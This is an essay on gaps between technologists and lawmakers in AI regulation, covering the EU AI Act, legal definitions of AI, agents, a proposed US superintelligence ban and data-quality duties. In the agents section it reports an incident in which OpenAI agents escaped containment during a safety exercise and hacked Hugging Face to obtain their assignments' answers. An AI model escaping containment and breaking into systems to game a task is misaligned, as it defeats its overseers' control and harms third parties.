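# Misunderstandings between technologists and policymakers in AI regulation, and what efforts to bridge them have achieved

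## How engineers and lawmakers work, and what makes a good rule

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and technical standards that govern how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It is new and has grown quickly. US legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related measures between January 2023 and January 2025, according to *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025) from CNTR, a research centre on technology and society at Brown University. The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024.

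Technologists and policymakers have to work together on such rules. Technologists have trained to build or study computer systems, and work in companies, universities or governments. Policymakers are the legislators, legislators' aides, regulators and officials who write, adopt or enforce rules. Few people have trained as both, and each group holds some false beliefs about the other's subject. A misunderstanding is a false belief about how a technology or a rule works. It differs from a disagreement over values, in which both sides may know the facts but want different things, and from a conflict of interest, in which somebody stands to gain from a particular wording. People often confuse the three in public argument, usually by accusing an opponent of not understanding the technology.

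### From bill to enforcement

A rule usually starts as a bill, a draft law that a legislator introduces and committees amend. In the US, it becomes a statute once the legislature passes it and the president or governor signs it. Statutes tend to use general words such as "accurate" or "reasonable care", so they often leave the detail to an agency, which writes a more specific rule after seeking public comment. Engineers negotiate more detailed technical standards in standards bodies, setting out what to measure and how. Some of these standards carry legal weight in the EU. The European Commission explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Finally, officials enforce the rules by inspecting products, reading audits, imposing fines or defending decisions in court.

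Technical knowledge can enter at any of these steps. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI policy documents from the EU, the US and China, divides the work into informing priorities, turning them into requirements that someone can check, and enforcing those requirements. It gives an example of what happens when the knowledge is missing. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They classed it as low-risk, so it did not receive closer scrutiny. Engineers, not legislators, made this mistake, in a classification that few people outside the agency would have read.

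The EU AI Act is the broadest AI law to date. The Commission proposed it in 2021, the EU published the final text in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and the last of its duties will apply from August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, document the system, meet data requirements and pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements before sale. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots carry transparency duties, such as telling users that a machine produced the content.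 The lowest level carries no duties, and the Council of the EU gives spam filters and video games as examples. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" when its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Makers of such models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents.

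### Four kinds of gap

Some of the misunderstandings come from vocabulary. In *Technologists vs. Policy Makers*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives the example of "trust", which technologists use to mean controls on behaviour and policymakers use to mean confidence in institutions and not having to worry. An engineer can therefore call bitcoin trusted because the cryptography is strong, while a legislator cannot see how a system can be called trusted if you lose all your money by forgetting a key. Technologists and policymakers will likewise read a bill that asks for "trustworthy AI" differently.

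The two groups also differ in how readily they accept conflicting answers. Schneier retells a story from Brian Carver, a Google lawyer who used to teach law at Berkeley, where a few computer science students took his classes each year. Carver would hand out two court cases with nearly identical facts and opposite rulings. The law students accepted this, but the computer scientists were appalled that there was no single correct answer. The groups also differ in the evidence they use to decide whether to act. A single shocking event often drives policy, as with the FBI's wish to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, while technologists argue from the general case, such as what strong encryption does for everyone's security.

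Engineers and lawmakers also work on different timetables. Schneier writes that engineers long treated 18 months as the outer limit for getting a product out, and now ship changes continuously. A US federal law can take years to pass, and Congress may then not return to the subject for a decade or more. The EU's AI Act, for example, was still a draft when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Council and the Parliament had to add one.

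The most damaging gap arises when a rule assumes a technical method that does not exist. Reuel and colleagues looked for such assumptions in mid-2024 and found them in all three jurisdictions. The AI Act requires makers of the largest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and researchers doubted how much the existing ones measured. The Act also requires attention to bias in data sets, though engineers had no agreed way to measure fairness. A weaker example they cite is President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (revoked by President Trump in January 2025) on detecting AI-generated content. Detection was hard unless the maker had put a hidden mark in the content, but the order asked officials to support the development of detection methods and did not assume that they already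 worked.

Another of their cases separates the problem of complying with a rule from the problem of checking compliance, which people tend to confuse. The same order required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models. Any company could do that, but the government had no way to check whether somebody was training one without reporting it.

### What technologists get wrong

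Policymakers who understand a technology can still disagree with technologists about what to do. Schneier learned this around 1993 or 1994, when he went to Washington with a group of cryptographers to argue for strong encryption. The government was then promoting the Clipper Chip, a National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in way for the authorities to listen in. The group met Ed Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, who knew the subject better than almost anyone in Congress and was on their side. Markey opposed forcing the chip on phone providers, but he also wanted the cryptographers to reach a compromise with the FBI. This astonished them, because they had thought that having the right answer was enough. Schneier concluded that technologists want solutions, while policymakers want consensus.

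The cryptographers were wrong about how Congress works, but Markey was not confused about encryption. They may still have been right that no safe compromise existed, and Schneier adds that good policymakers know consensus cannot change the value of pi. This account is one participant's memory of a meeting decades ago, and he calls his contrasts generalisations, but a more recent and better documented case follows the same pattern.

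*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, describes how companies test algorithms for bias. Many use the "80% rule" of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination. Under this rule, selecting minority applicants at less than 80% of the rate for the majority group counts as initial evidence of discrimination. For example, an employer that selects 50% of majority applicants and 35% of minority applicants has a ratio of 70%. Companies have turned the 80% figure into a target, but the rule is only guidance and does not cover everything that discrimination law forbids. Worse, engineers commonly reach the target by deleting inputs that correlate with race or sex, and one of those inputs may be the best predictor of who can do the job.

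Some writers think policymakers already listen to technologists too much. Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued this in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. His main example is a task force that Congress created to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The concern behind it was economic, that perhaps only big companies could afford to do AI research, but Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They produced a 104-page report that detailed how to run the resource but had only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt adds that market research showed the cost of computing was mostly not a serious barrier to entry.

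That last point is contestable. Guha and colleagues list control of the best systems by a few large companies among the harms behind calls for regulation, and they cite computer scientists who blame the cost of computing. The complaint about the report's two paragraphs stands either way. A bigger problem is that Mittelsteadt counts Silicon Valley executives as technologists when he puts 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee on the technical side. A senator who defers to a robotics professor may miss problems of economics or law, but one who asks the head of an AI company whether AI companies should need licences may get advice that serves the company. Mittelsteadt does not dispute that agencies lack technical skill, but he objects to making technologists the only experts at the top.

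### Do lawmakers need to use AI?

In September 2026, the Axios article *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never or rarely used AI. Several held senior posts. "Heavens no," said Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee for energy and commerce, did not think he had ever used it. Sheldon Whitehouse, a senator from Rhode Island, had used only the AI text that appears when he searches on Google. Age explains only part of this. Andy Beshear, the governor of Kentucky, is 48 and gave much the same answer as Whitehouse, while Don Beyer, a 76-year-old congressman, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

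Some of their colleagues were dismayed. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said he used AI for everything and could not believe that any senator did not. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said experience with it helps when you start to legislate. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, said you have to understand what the technology can do before you can work out what to do about it. Pallone's office disagreed, saying in a statement that nobody has to take heroin to know that it needs regulating, and Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment over it.

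Pallone's comparison helps answer whether to regulate AI, but is much less useful for deciding how, since drug laws rely on pharmacologists who know exactly what each substance does. A legislator who never uses AI can still write a decent bill if somebody in the office knows the subject, but congressional offices are short of such people. Personal use also teaches little of what a bill needs. An afternoon with a chatbot doesn't show a legislator what training compute is or whether anyone can audit a hiring tool. It can even mislead. The one AI tool Kaine knew summarised email chains and often got them wrong, which is a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do. The interviews are weak evidence because the reporters did not draw a random sample. Nobody has compared the bills of members who use AI with the bills of members who don't.

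### What makes a good rule

To say whether better understanding leads to better rules, one needs a notion of a good rule that does not depend on liking its politics. Rule quality has five parts:

1. The rule uses accurate terms.
2. The people it binds can comply with it.
3. Somebody can enforce it.
4. It achieves its aim.
5. It survives technical change.

A rule can do well on one of these and fail on another. Guha and colleagues give an example from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell from the results whether a given person is in the data. In its basic form, the method guarantees that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the engineer chooses ε. The factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, which is strong protection, and about 22,000 when ε = 10, which is almost none. A law that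 required differential privacy without specifying ε would use an accurate term and every company could comply with it, but it might protect nobody.

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP raises the same issue. Danger cannot be measured directly, so the Act uses training compute, which developers can count, as a proxy. Precise wording cannot settle whether compute tracks danger, or for how many years it will.

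CNTR's researchers have tried to score AI bills systematically with a framework called AISLE. It consists of yes/no questions in categories such as accountability, data protection and bias, and a bill's score in each category is the percentage of questions answered yes. In 2025, they tried the first version on 23 bills. Of these, 95% defined AI or automated decision systems, 30% defined anything related to generative AI, and one set a numerical threshold based on resources such as computing power. The researchers acknowledged that they had few scorers and that individual bias could affect the results. The later version has 159 questions, according to Brown University (2026). CNTR (2026) reported that 25 students scored 136 bills in the spring of 2026, with at least one graduate student and two undergraduates reading each bill.

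That makes the scores more reliable, but they still don't measure a bill's quality. The questions published in CNTR (2025) include whether a bill defines AI, names an enforcer and requires audits by outside experts. A yes means only that the clause exists, not that the definition fits real systems, that the enforcer has staff or that any auditor knows how to do the audit. A long bill full of impossible duties would outscore a short one that works. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who leads CNTR, says the aim is to show what bills cover, not to call them good or bad. On the five criteria, AISLE helps somewhat with terms and enforcement, and hardly at all with the rest.

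Two newer instruments are also limited in what they can show about whether a rule works. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) has a language model score bills from 0 to 100 on weighted criteria, using a list of typical phrases such as "shall conduct testing". It measures relevance and alignment, not effectiveness. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) breaks broad worries such as misuse into questions that public evidence can answer, and examines enforcement separately, which comes closer to measuring effectiveness. But a rule has to be in force for a while before anyone can tell whether it achieves its aim. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody can tell yet whether they work.

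Adding up points is also a problem because some of the goals conflict. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of the argument by Guha and colleagues, warns that many of the goals people set for AI "cannot be jointly satisfied". The clearest conflict is between bias testing and privacy. Testing whether a system treats racial groups differently requires data on people's race, but privacy law requires organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. US federal agencies work under such a law, the Privacy Act of 1974, and when a presidential order required them to assess racial disparities in their programmes, 21 of 25 reported data problems that got in the way. AISLE gives a bill one yes for mentioning data minimisation and another for requiring that somebody monitor bias, so a bill with both scores higher even though it gives the agency that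 must obey it conflicting duties. A legislator can resolve the conflict by saying which goal gives way and when. Engineers can explain this choice between values, but they have no special authority to make it.

### Misunderstanding, disagreement or interest?

When a rule turns out badly, the cause was a misunderstanding if somebody believed something false and would have written the rule differently on learning the truth. Better advice might have prevented it. If both sides knew the facts and still wanted different things, as Markey and the cryptographers did over compromise with the FBI, it was a disagreement, and a briefing will not resolve it. If the wording suited a party that had pushed for it, there is reason to suspect that the party's interests shaped the rule. Drafts, public comments and lobbying records help to tell these causes apart. A change of position after an explanation is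 good evidence of an honest mistake, while a supposed mistake that persists after several explanations and earns somebody money looks deliberate.

The extreme form of the last case is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Moritz von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, distinguishes three routes to it. Material capture works through donations and jobs, and cultural capture through status and friendship, as regulators come to see the industry's people as their own. Information capture matters most in a technical field. Companies flood a regulator with complex material, or hand over only the evidence that suits them, and the regulator cannot check it independently. At its strongest, capture leaves the public worse off than having no rule would. Yet regulators cannot keep their distance from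 companies, because much of the knowledge they need exists only inside them. The problem is acute for standards bodies because, as Reuel and colleagues point out, they rely mostly on contributors from the industry that will have to follow the standard.

Often more than one of the three applies. Von Knebel also uses the 737 MAX, but as an example of regulatory capture. In his account, Boeing had lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own work, and safety problems went unnoticed because the company was in effect regulating itself. Reuel and colleagues also mention industry pressure, but they emphasize what the agency's engineers failed to understand. Both accounts can be true. The engineers held a false belief about a piece of software, and the arrangement Boeing had lobbied for made them less likely to find out. A training course might have corrected the belief, but it would not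 have changed the arrangement.

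## Defining AI in law, from simple statistics to agents and superintelligence

A law on AI has to say what AI is, and the answer decides who must obey it. Take a bank that wants to know how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. It might use logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have relied on for decades. The method adds up weighted facts about the applicant, for instance

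z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debt as a share of income),

and turns the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). An applicant with two missed payments and debts worth 40% of income has z = −0.6, which gives a chance of default of about 35%. Nobody at the bank picked the weights. A computer found the ones that best fit the records of past borrowers.

People disagree about whether a credit-scoring formula is AI or just statistics. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties cover credit scoring, so they apply if the formula is an AI system. If it isn't, the Act imposes no duties, and only ordinary lending and privacy law protects applicants.

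### How researchers and policy documents define AI

In 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues tested whether policy documents use "AI" in the same sense as AI researchers do. Their paper, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), borrows a typology from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The typology sorts definitions by whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal of rationality, and by whether they look at how machines think or at what they do. The paper gives an example of each type, and how well a credit score fits the definition differs from one to the next.

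| Type | Example | Does it cover the credit score? |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Alan Turing Institute: making computers do what takes intelligence when people do it | Yes, if judging a borrower takes intelligence |
| Human thought | Deutsche Telekom: machines that imitate human intelligence | Probably not, since the formula does not copy a loan officer's thinking |
| Ideal behaviour | European Commission: systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy towards goals | Yes if the score decides, doubtful if it only advises |
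| Ideal thought | Google: programming that learns and adapts | Partly, since it learns its weights once and adapts only when the bank refits it |

Krafft and colleagues first asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies relied on AI, without giving them a definition. Of the researchers, 93% said Siri did, 80% said automated licence plate readers did, 74% said police software that compares booking photos did, and 60% said the Roomba vacuum cleaner did. Hardly any said an infrared camera did, and none said binoculars did. Only 18 people wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were of the ideal type. A second survey, of 86 researchers, is better evidence. In that survey, 65% chose an ideal-type example as the best definition.

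Of the 40 policy documents, published between 2017 and 2019, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the others, 57% of the definitions compared machines with humans. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions.

Krafft and colleagues worried that policymakers who picture human-like machines would overlook the systems already in use. Some of the group had earlier found that city employees in Seattle did not think of licence plate readers as AI. Of the researchers surveyed, 83% considered discrimination relevant to AI, 82% economic inequality, and 42% threats to humanity's existence.

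The difference in wording is fairly well established, but the study did not test whether it leads anyone to overlook anything. It did not ask participants, for example, to apply a human-type definition to a licence plate reader. The link between a definition's wording and what people overlook seems loose, since the Turing Institute's human-type definition covers a credit score more easily than Google's does. The documents also represent policymakers only roughly, because companies such as Microsoft wrote some of them.

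A later study found that US state policymakers dwelt on present harms and left out futuristic ones, the opposite of what Krafft and colleagues had feared. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, which it uses to represent research on human-computer interaction and related fields. None of the state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, a risk raised in 48% of the research documents. Half of the state reports mentioned systems that work worse for some groups, compared with 17% of the research documents. The absence of the first risk from all 18 reports is striking, even though the comparison is lopsided because the repository draws on documents that set out to list risks, while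 some of the state reports run to only a few pages.

Definitions were as much of a problem for the committees as they were in the earlier documents. Some committees offered none, and Oregon's described producing one as its purpose. Illinois defined generative AI as "systems that simulate human-produced content", which describes the output but not how the systems produce it. Migineishvili and colleagues blame such vagueness for the many recommendations to hold more discussions or set up more committees. They may be right, but Vermont's committee advised against new AI regulation and may not have wanted any.

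### The OECD wording and the AI Act

Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. It covered any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans define, and that influences a real or virtual environment. The credit score easily fits this definition, since it predicts default and the prediction influences who gets a loan. A spreadsheet in which a manager has typed "reject anyone with three missed payments" also fits.

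The OECD later revised the wording to say that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs include "content", so the definition covers chatbots and image generators. The objectives may be "explicit or implicit", so a system qualifies even if nobody wrote its goals down. Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows this text closely, adding that the system works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

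Most of these phrases exclude very little. "Varying levels" sets no clear minimum, and "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so it doesn't matter that the bank's formula stays fixed between refits. That leaves "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the word is ambiguous. When the bank scores an applicant, the computer only does the formula's arithmetic. The inference took place earlier, when a computer worked out the weights from past loans. The Act's preamble counts deriving a model from data as inference, so the bank's system is covered. The preamble also excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people.

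Now suppose that a second bank's credit committee happens to settle on the same numbers, −3, 0.8 and 2, through discussion. Both banks give every applicant the same score, and an unfair score does the same harm at either bank, but only the first bank has an AI system.

### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have avoided some of this trouble. It listed AI techniques in an annex, including "statistical approaches", so logistic regression counted as AI. The final Act dropped the list. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the new definition exclude four kinds of software: tools for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics such as those in older chess programs, and simple predictors such as a forecast that repeats the past average.

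The guidelines mention logistic regression in the first group, as a well-established method. They accept that such models can infer, but say that the models don't go beyond basic data processing, and they treat many years of use as a sign of this. A bank that reads this as an exemption for its credit score could be wrong, because the passage is about software that speeds up or approximates optimisation methods, and its examples, such as allocating bandwidth on a satellite network, have little to do with lending. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and a judge could well ask how a system that infers can fall outside a definition that depends on inference.

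Since the Commission acknowledged that logistic regression infers, the exclusion looks more like a choice to spare familiar methods than a technical misunderstanding. That choice is odd for lending, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk for the effects it can have on people, which don't depend on the method's age.

### Agents

The AI Act has no separate definition of an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. Most agents are language models that run in a loop. The model writes text, ordinary software carries it out as a command and returns the result, and the model writes again. A bank could give an agent the credit formula as a tool, along with permission to look up applicants and send refusals. The formula would be unchanged, but refusals could go out without an employee looking at the case.

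In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven documents describe agents with what six developers publish about them, and sorted the errors they found into four categories.

Osmond and Jego's most convincing objection is about the number of agents. The EU's data protection supervisor and a Commission report on the market both reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working under a coordinator. By that definition, the bank's single agent isn't agentic, even though it can refuse loans by itself. Osmond and Jego also object to claims about learning and memory, such as the New South Wales government's statement that an agent "adapts continuously through learning". In most agents, the underlying model doesn't change once it is in use. The software saves notes and pastes the relevant ones into later prompts. A law that got this wrong might require a new certificate for a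 system whose model hasn't changed. But saved notes can change what an agent does, so testing it only on its first day wouldn't be enough either.

Osmond and Jego's objection to "levels of autonomy" is weaker. They argue that autonomy has no degrees because a system either has the loop or doesn't. But the bank could have a clerk approve every refusal, only refusals of large loans, or none, and the difference would matter to a regulator. The paper itself distinguishes "Level 3" agents from Levels 4 and 5.

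The last category is anthropomorphism, the use of words such as "reason", "plan" and "decide" for software that predicts text. Osmond and Jego want rules to focus on permissions, access controls and the code around the model. This is sensible because an inspector can check those things, but their own proposed definition describes agents as "perceiving context, planning" and adapting. They also write that an agent's instructions and permissions strictly bound what it does. However, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The access controls failed in that incident, and a regulator also needs to know what an agent can do when such controls fail.

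They also argue that the AI Act does not make clear who is responsible when a company builds an agent around someone else's model. Article 25 partly settles this. A company that repurposes an existing system for a high-risk use, such as credit scoring, takes on the provider's legal duties.

Osmond and Jego blame the errors on computer scientists and engineers having had no meaningful part in drafting the definitions. They infer this from the errors themselves, citing no drafting records, membership lists or interviews, and there is evidence against it. One of the eleven documents comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which employs many scientists and engineers. Another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Stuart Russell co-wrote the OECD's public explanation of its revised definition. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, New Jersey's AI committee heard from 35 outside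 participants, including 19 from industry and 11 from universities, though surely not all of them were engineers.

Osmond and Jego criticise the Commission's market report for describing agents in human terms when it says that they "set goals, plan, and execute tasks", but they quote the same words from Google Cloud's documentation without complaint. At least some of the language that they blame on lawyers seems to have come from technology companies, and including those companies' engineers in the drafting might not have removed it.

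### Predictive and generative systems

Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that a single category of AI is too coarse. Developers train a predictive system, such as a credit-scoring model, for one task, using examples with known answers. A generative system, such as a chatbot, first learns to fill in missing parts of text or images, and people then use it for thousands of tasks that its makers may never have considered.

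The difference matters most for testing. To test the credit score, the bank can set aside the records of some past borrowers, run the formula on them and compare its predictions with who repaid. Another tester with the same records should get the same result. No equivalent set of records exists for a chatbot, because it has no single job. Developers test it on benchmark questions instead, but a good result is weak evidence of how well it will do a particular task, and a different prompt can change its behaviour. A law that requires "an evaluation" of both therefore requires two different kinds of test, and engineers know how to do only the first well.

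That doesn't mean the law should define the two separately and give each its own rules. A bank can ask a chatbot to assess a loan application, and the applicant then faces the same risk of unfair treatment as with the formula. Wang and Barocas accept this and recommend regulating uses and effects instead of technical features. They warn that rules for generative models in general end up relying on things that are easy to measure, such as training compute, which California used in a bill its governor vetoed. Such rules cover many systems but do little to address any particular harm. Regulating uses also leaves a gap, because a model that can break into other computers may be dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone has put it to a use the law names.

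### The case for broad definitions

Lawmakers sometimes choose a wide definition on purpose, for good reasons. One is that a definition based on technique treats the same harm differently, as in the case of the two banks with identical formulas. Krafft and colleagues add that a wide definition covers tools that already affect people, such as licence plate readers, which officials may not recognise as AI. Narrow definitions are also easier for companies to avoid. A lender could switch to an exempt method or argue that its software only assists a human, and New York City's narrowed definition of hiring software leaves room for that argument. Wide definitions also last longer. The OECD's needed only modest changes to cover chatbots, while any list of techniques from 2019 would have needed regular updating.

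Duties under the AI Act depend on what a system does, not just on whether it counts as AI, and a spam filter that counts as AI has none. The usual objection to a broad definition, that covering spreadsheets will overload small firms with paperwork, is therefore mostly untrue of the Act. A broad definition does much more harm in a law where meeting the definition is itself the offence.

### The superintelligence bill

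Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced such a law in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, gives two tests for superintelligence. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The credit score meets neither test because it can only predict defaults, though it may well do that better than a loan officer.

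The word "match" sets a lower bar than the bill's name suggests. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, summarised the first test as exceeding human ability, which sounds like a future technology. But a system that only matches people across many tasks is much closer to what companies already sell.

The bill also covers "precursor" traits, which the summary leaves out. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the relevant text. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One is the ability to automate AI research and development, or to "greatly accelerate" it. Another is the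 ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can hack into computers in this way and automate research to build smarter AI. The article also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

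The charge seems right, but it doesn't show that the sponsors misunderstood the technology. They probably meant to cover current models, since they described those models as dangerous and wrote a bill that also pauses advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. Sanders pointed to the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill, and Cappelletti quotes him asking whether people really want a system that could act "independently of human control". One argument for banning precursors is that a ban on finished superintelligence alone would take effect after somebody had built it, which on the sponsors' view may be too late.

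Technologists are on both sides. A researcher in OpenAI's safety group endorsed the bill, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The two sides disagree about how likely disaster is and what it is worth giving up to avoid it, and a briefing on how the models work would not resolve this.

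Some of the drafting is hard to defend, even for someone who shares the sponsors' fears. The bill sets no threshold for "automate". Read literally, it would ban software that engineers have used for more than a decade to try out training settings automatically, because that automates a small part of AI research. Because the bill forbids possession, it could also apply to a student who has downloaded a free model with one of the traits. The penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People facing prison need to be able to tell in advance whether their software is illegal, and they can't do that from the phrase "could lead to".

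In November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. He would first have to define the term, which the current bill uses once without a definition.

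## The EU AI Act's demand for error-free data and the missing standards

If a bank's credit score counts as AI in the EU, the bank also has duties under Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the records, such as past loans, that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal required those data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any large data set meets. The final law asks for data that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", which a bank can try to achieve.

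The new wording doesn't settle how much effort is enough. The EU left such details to harmonised standards, and gave CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, until April 2025 to produce them. The standard on data is still unfinished. In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were missing.

### How the wording changed

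Researchers objected to the proposal early on. In 2022, the computer scientist Liza argued in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* that nobody could check a data set for completeness, because there is no theory of how much data a complex model needs before it works reliably on new cases. Developers use rules of thumb, such as a multiple of the number of features in the data, and then test the result. Liza also pointed out that many models learn from unlabelled text or images, where it is unclear what would count as an error. Liza quotes another researcher, Fiazza, who saw a particular problem in medical robotics, where complete data would have to include rare diseases and unusual anatomy.

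The objection to "free of errors" is sound, but Liza overstates the objection about the quantity of data. The proposal required "a prior assessment" of how much data a developer needed. Liza takes this as a demand for an exact figure, but an assessment can be an estimate. For example, a bank can train its model on a quarter of its loans, then half, then all of them, and see whether the predictions are still improving. Legislators kept this duty and dropped only the word "prior". Liza also attributes the Commission's proposal to the European Parliament in one place and puts the error-free clause in the wrong paragraph. These mistakes don't affect the mathematics, but they show that engineers can misread laws too.

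The Commission's drafters may not have expected perfect data either. In the preamble to their proposal, they wrote that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, in view of the system's purpose. Courts read an article together with its preamble, so a judge might have been lenient, but a company deciding whether to sell a product could not count on that.

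The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added "to the best extent possible" in its negotiating position of December 2022. It said it had made the high-risk requirements more technically feasible and less burdensome, and gave data quality as an example. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 also dropped the demand for perfection, asking for data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for their purpose. The final text combines the Council's phrase about errors with the Parliament's "sufficiently representative". Neither position identifies who had asked for the change, and companies with messy records had as much reason to want it as statisticians did. Still, the lawmakers gave way on a technical point once others had explained it, which looks more like the correction of a drafting mistake than a fight over values.

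The European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces the current law, but the short summary above it omits the qualifier and says data sets must be relevant, representative "and free of errors". The Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding, but a small firm that read only the summary would think the 2021 rule still applied.

### What checking would cost a bank

Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and 2% of the labels, or 2,000, are wrong. (The figures in this example are invented.) If a clerk needs three minutes to compare a label with the loan file, checking every loan takes 5,000 hours and, at €40 an hour, costs €200,000.

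Clerks make mistakes too. Say they correct 90% of the wrong labels but spoil 0.5% of the right ones. After one round of checking, the number of errors left is

0.1 × 2,000 + 0.005 × 98,000 = 200 + 490 = 690.

A second round costs the bank another €200,000 and removes 124 errors, leaving about 566. More rounds will never bring the total much below 550, because by then the clerks add errors as fast as they remove them. The bank could do better by changing a label only when two clerks independently agree, but each round would then cost twice as much, and each further error would still cost more to remove than the last. Article 10 sets no stopping point, so on a literal reading of "the best extent possible", the bank has to continue for as long as it can afford another round.

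Some loans have no correct label. One borrower paid in full, but four months late. Another fell ill and agreed with the bank to repay 80%. Two experienced clerks could disagree about whether these people defaulted. The bank can settle this with a definition, for instance that any payment more than 90 days late is a default. The first borrower then counts as a defaulter even though she repaid everything. Whether that is an error depends on what the score is for, so the phrase "in view of the intended purpose", which is also in the final text, helps here.

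The number of errors is also a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 errors are false defaults among 5,000 customers with foreign names, because the bank's software failed to match their payments to their accounts. If 250 of these customers really defaulted, the true rate is 5%, but the records show 650 defaults, or 13%. A model trained on these records could estimate these customers' risk at more than twice its true level because of mistakes in 0.4% of the data. The same 400 mistakes spread randomly across all the loans would make little difference.

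A bank with a limited budget should therefore look for patterns in the errors before trying to remove them all. Another part of Article 10 already supports this approach by requiring developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Requiring data to be "free of errors" was a poor way to prevent the harms the law was meant to address.

### From legal duty to harmonised standard

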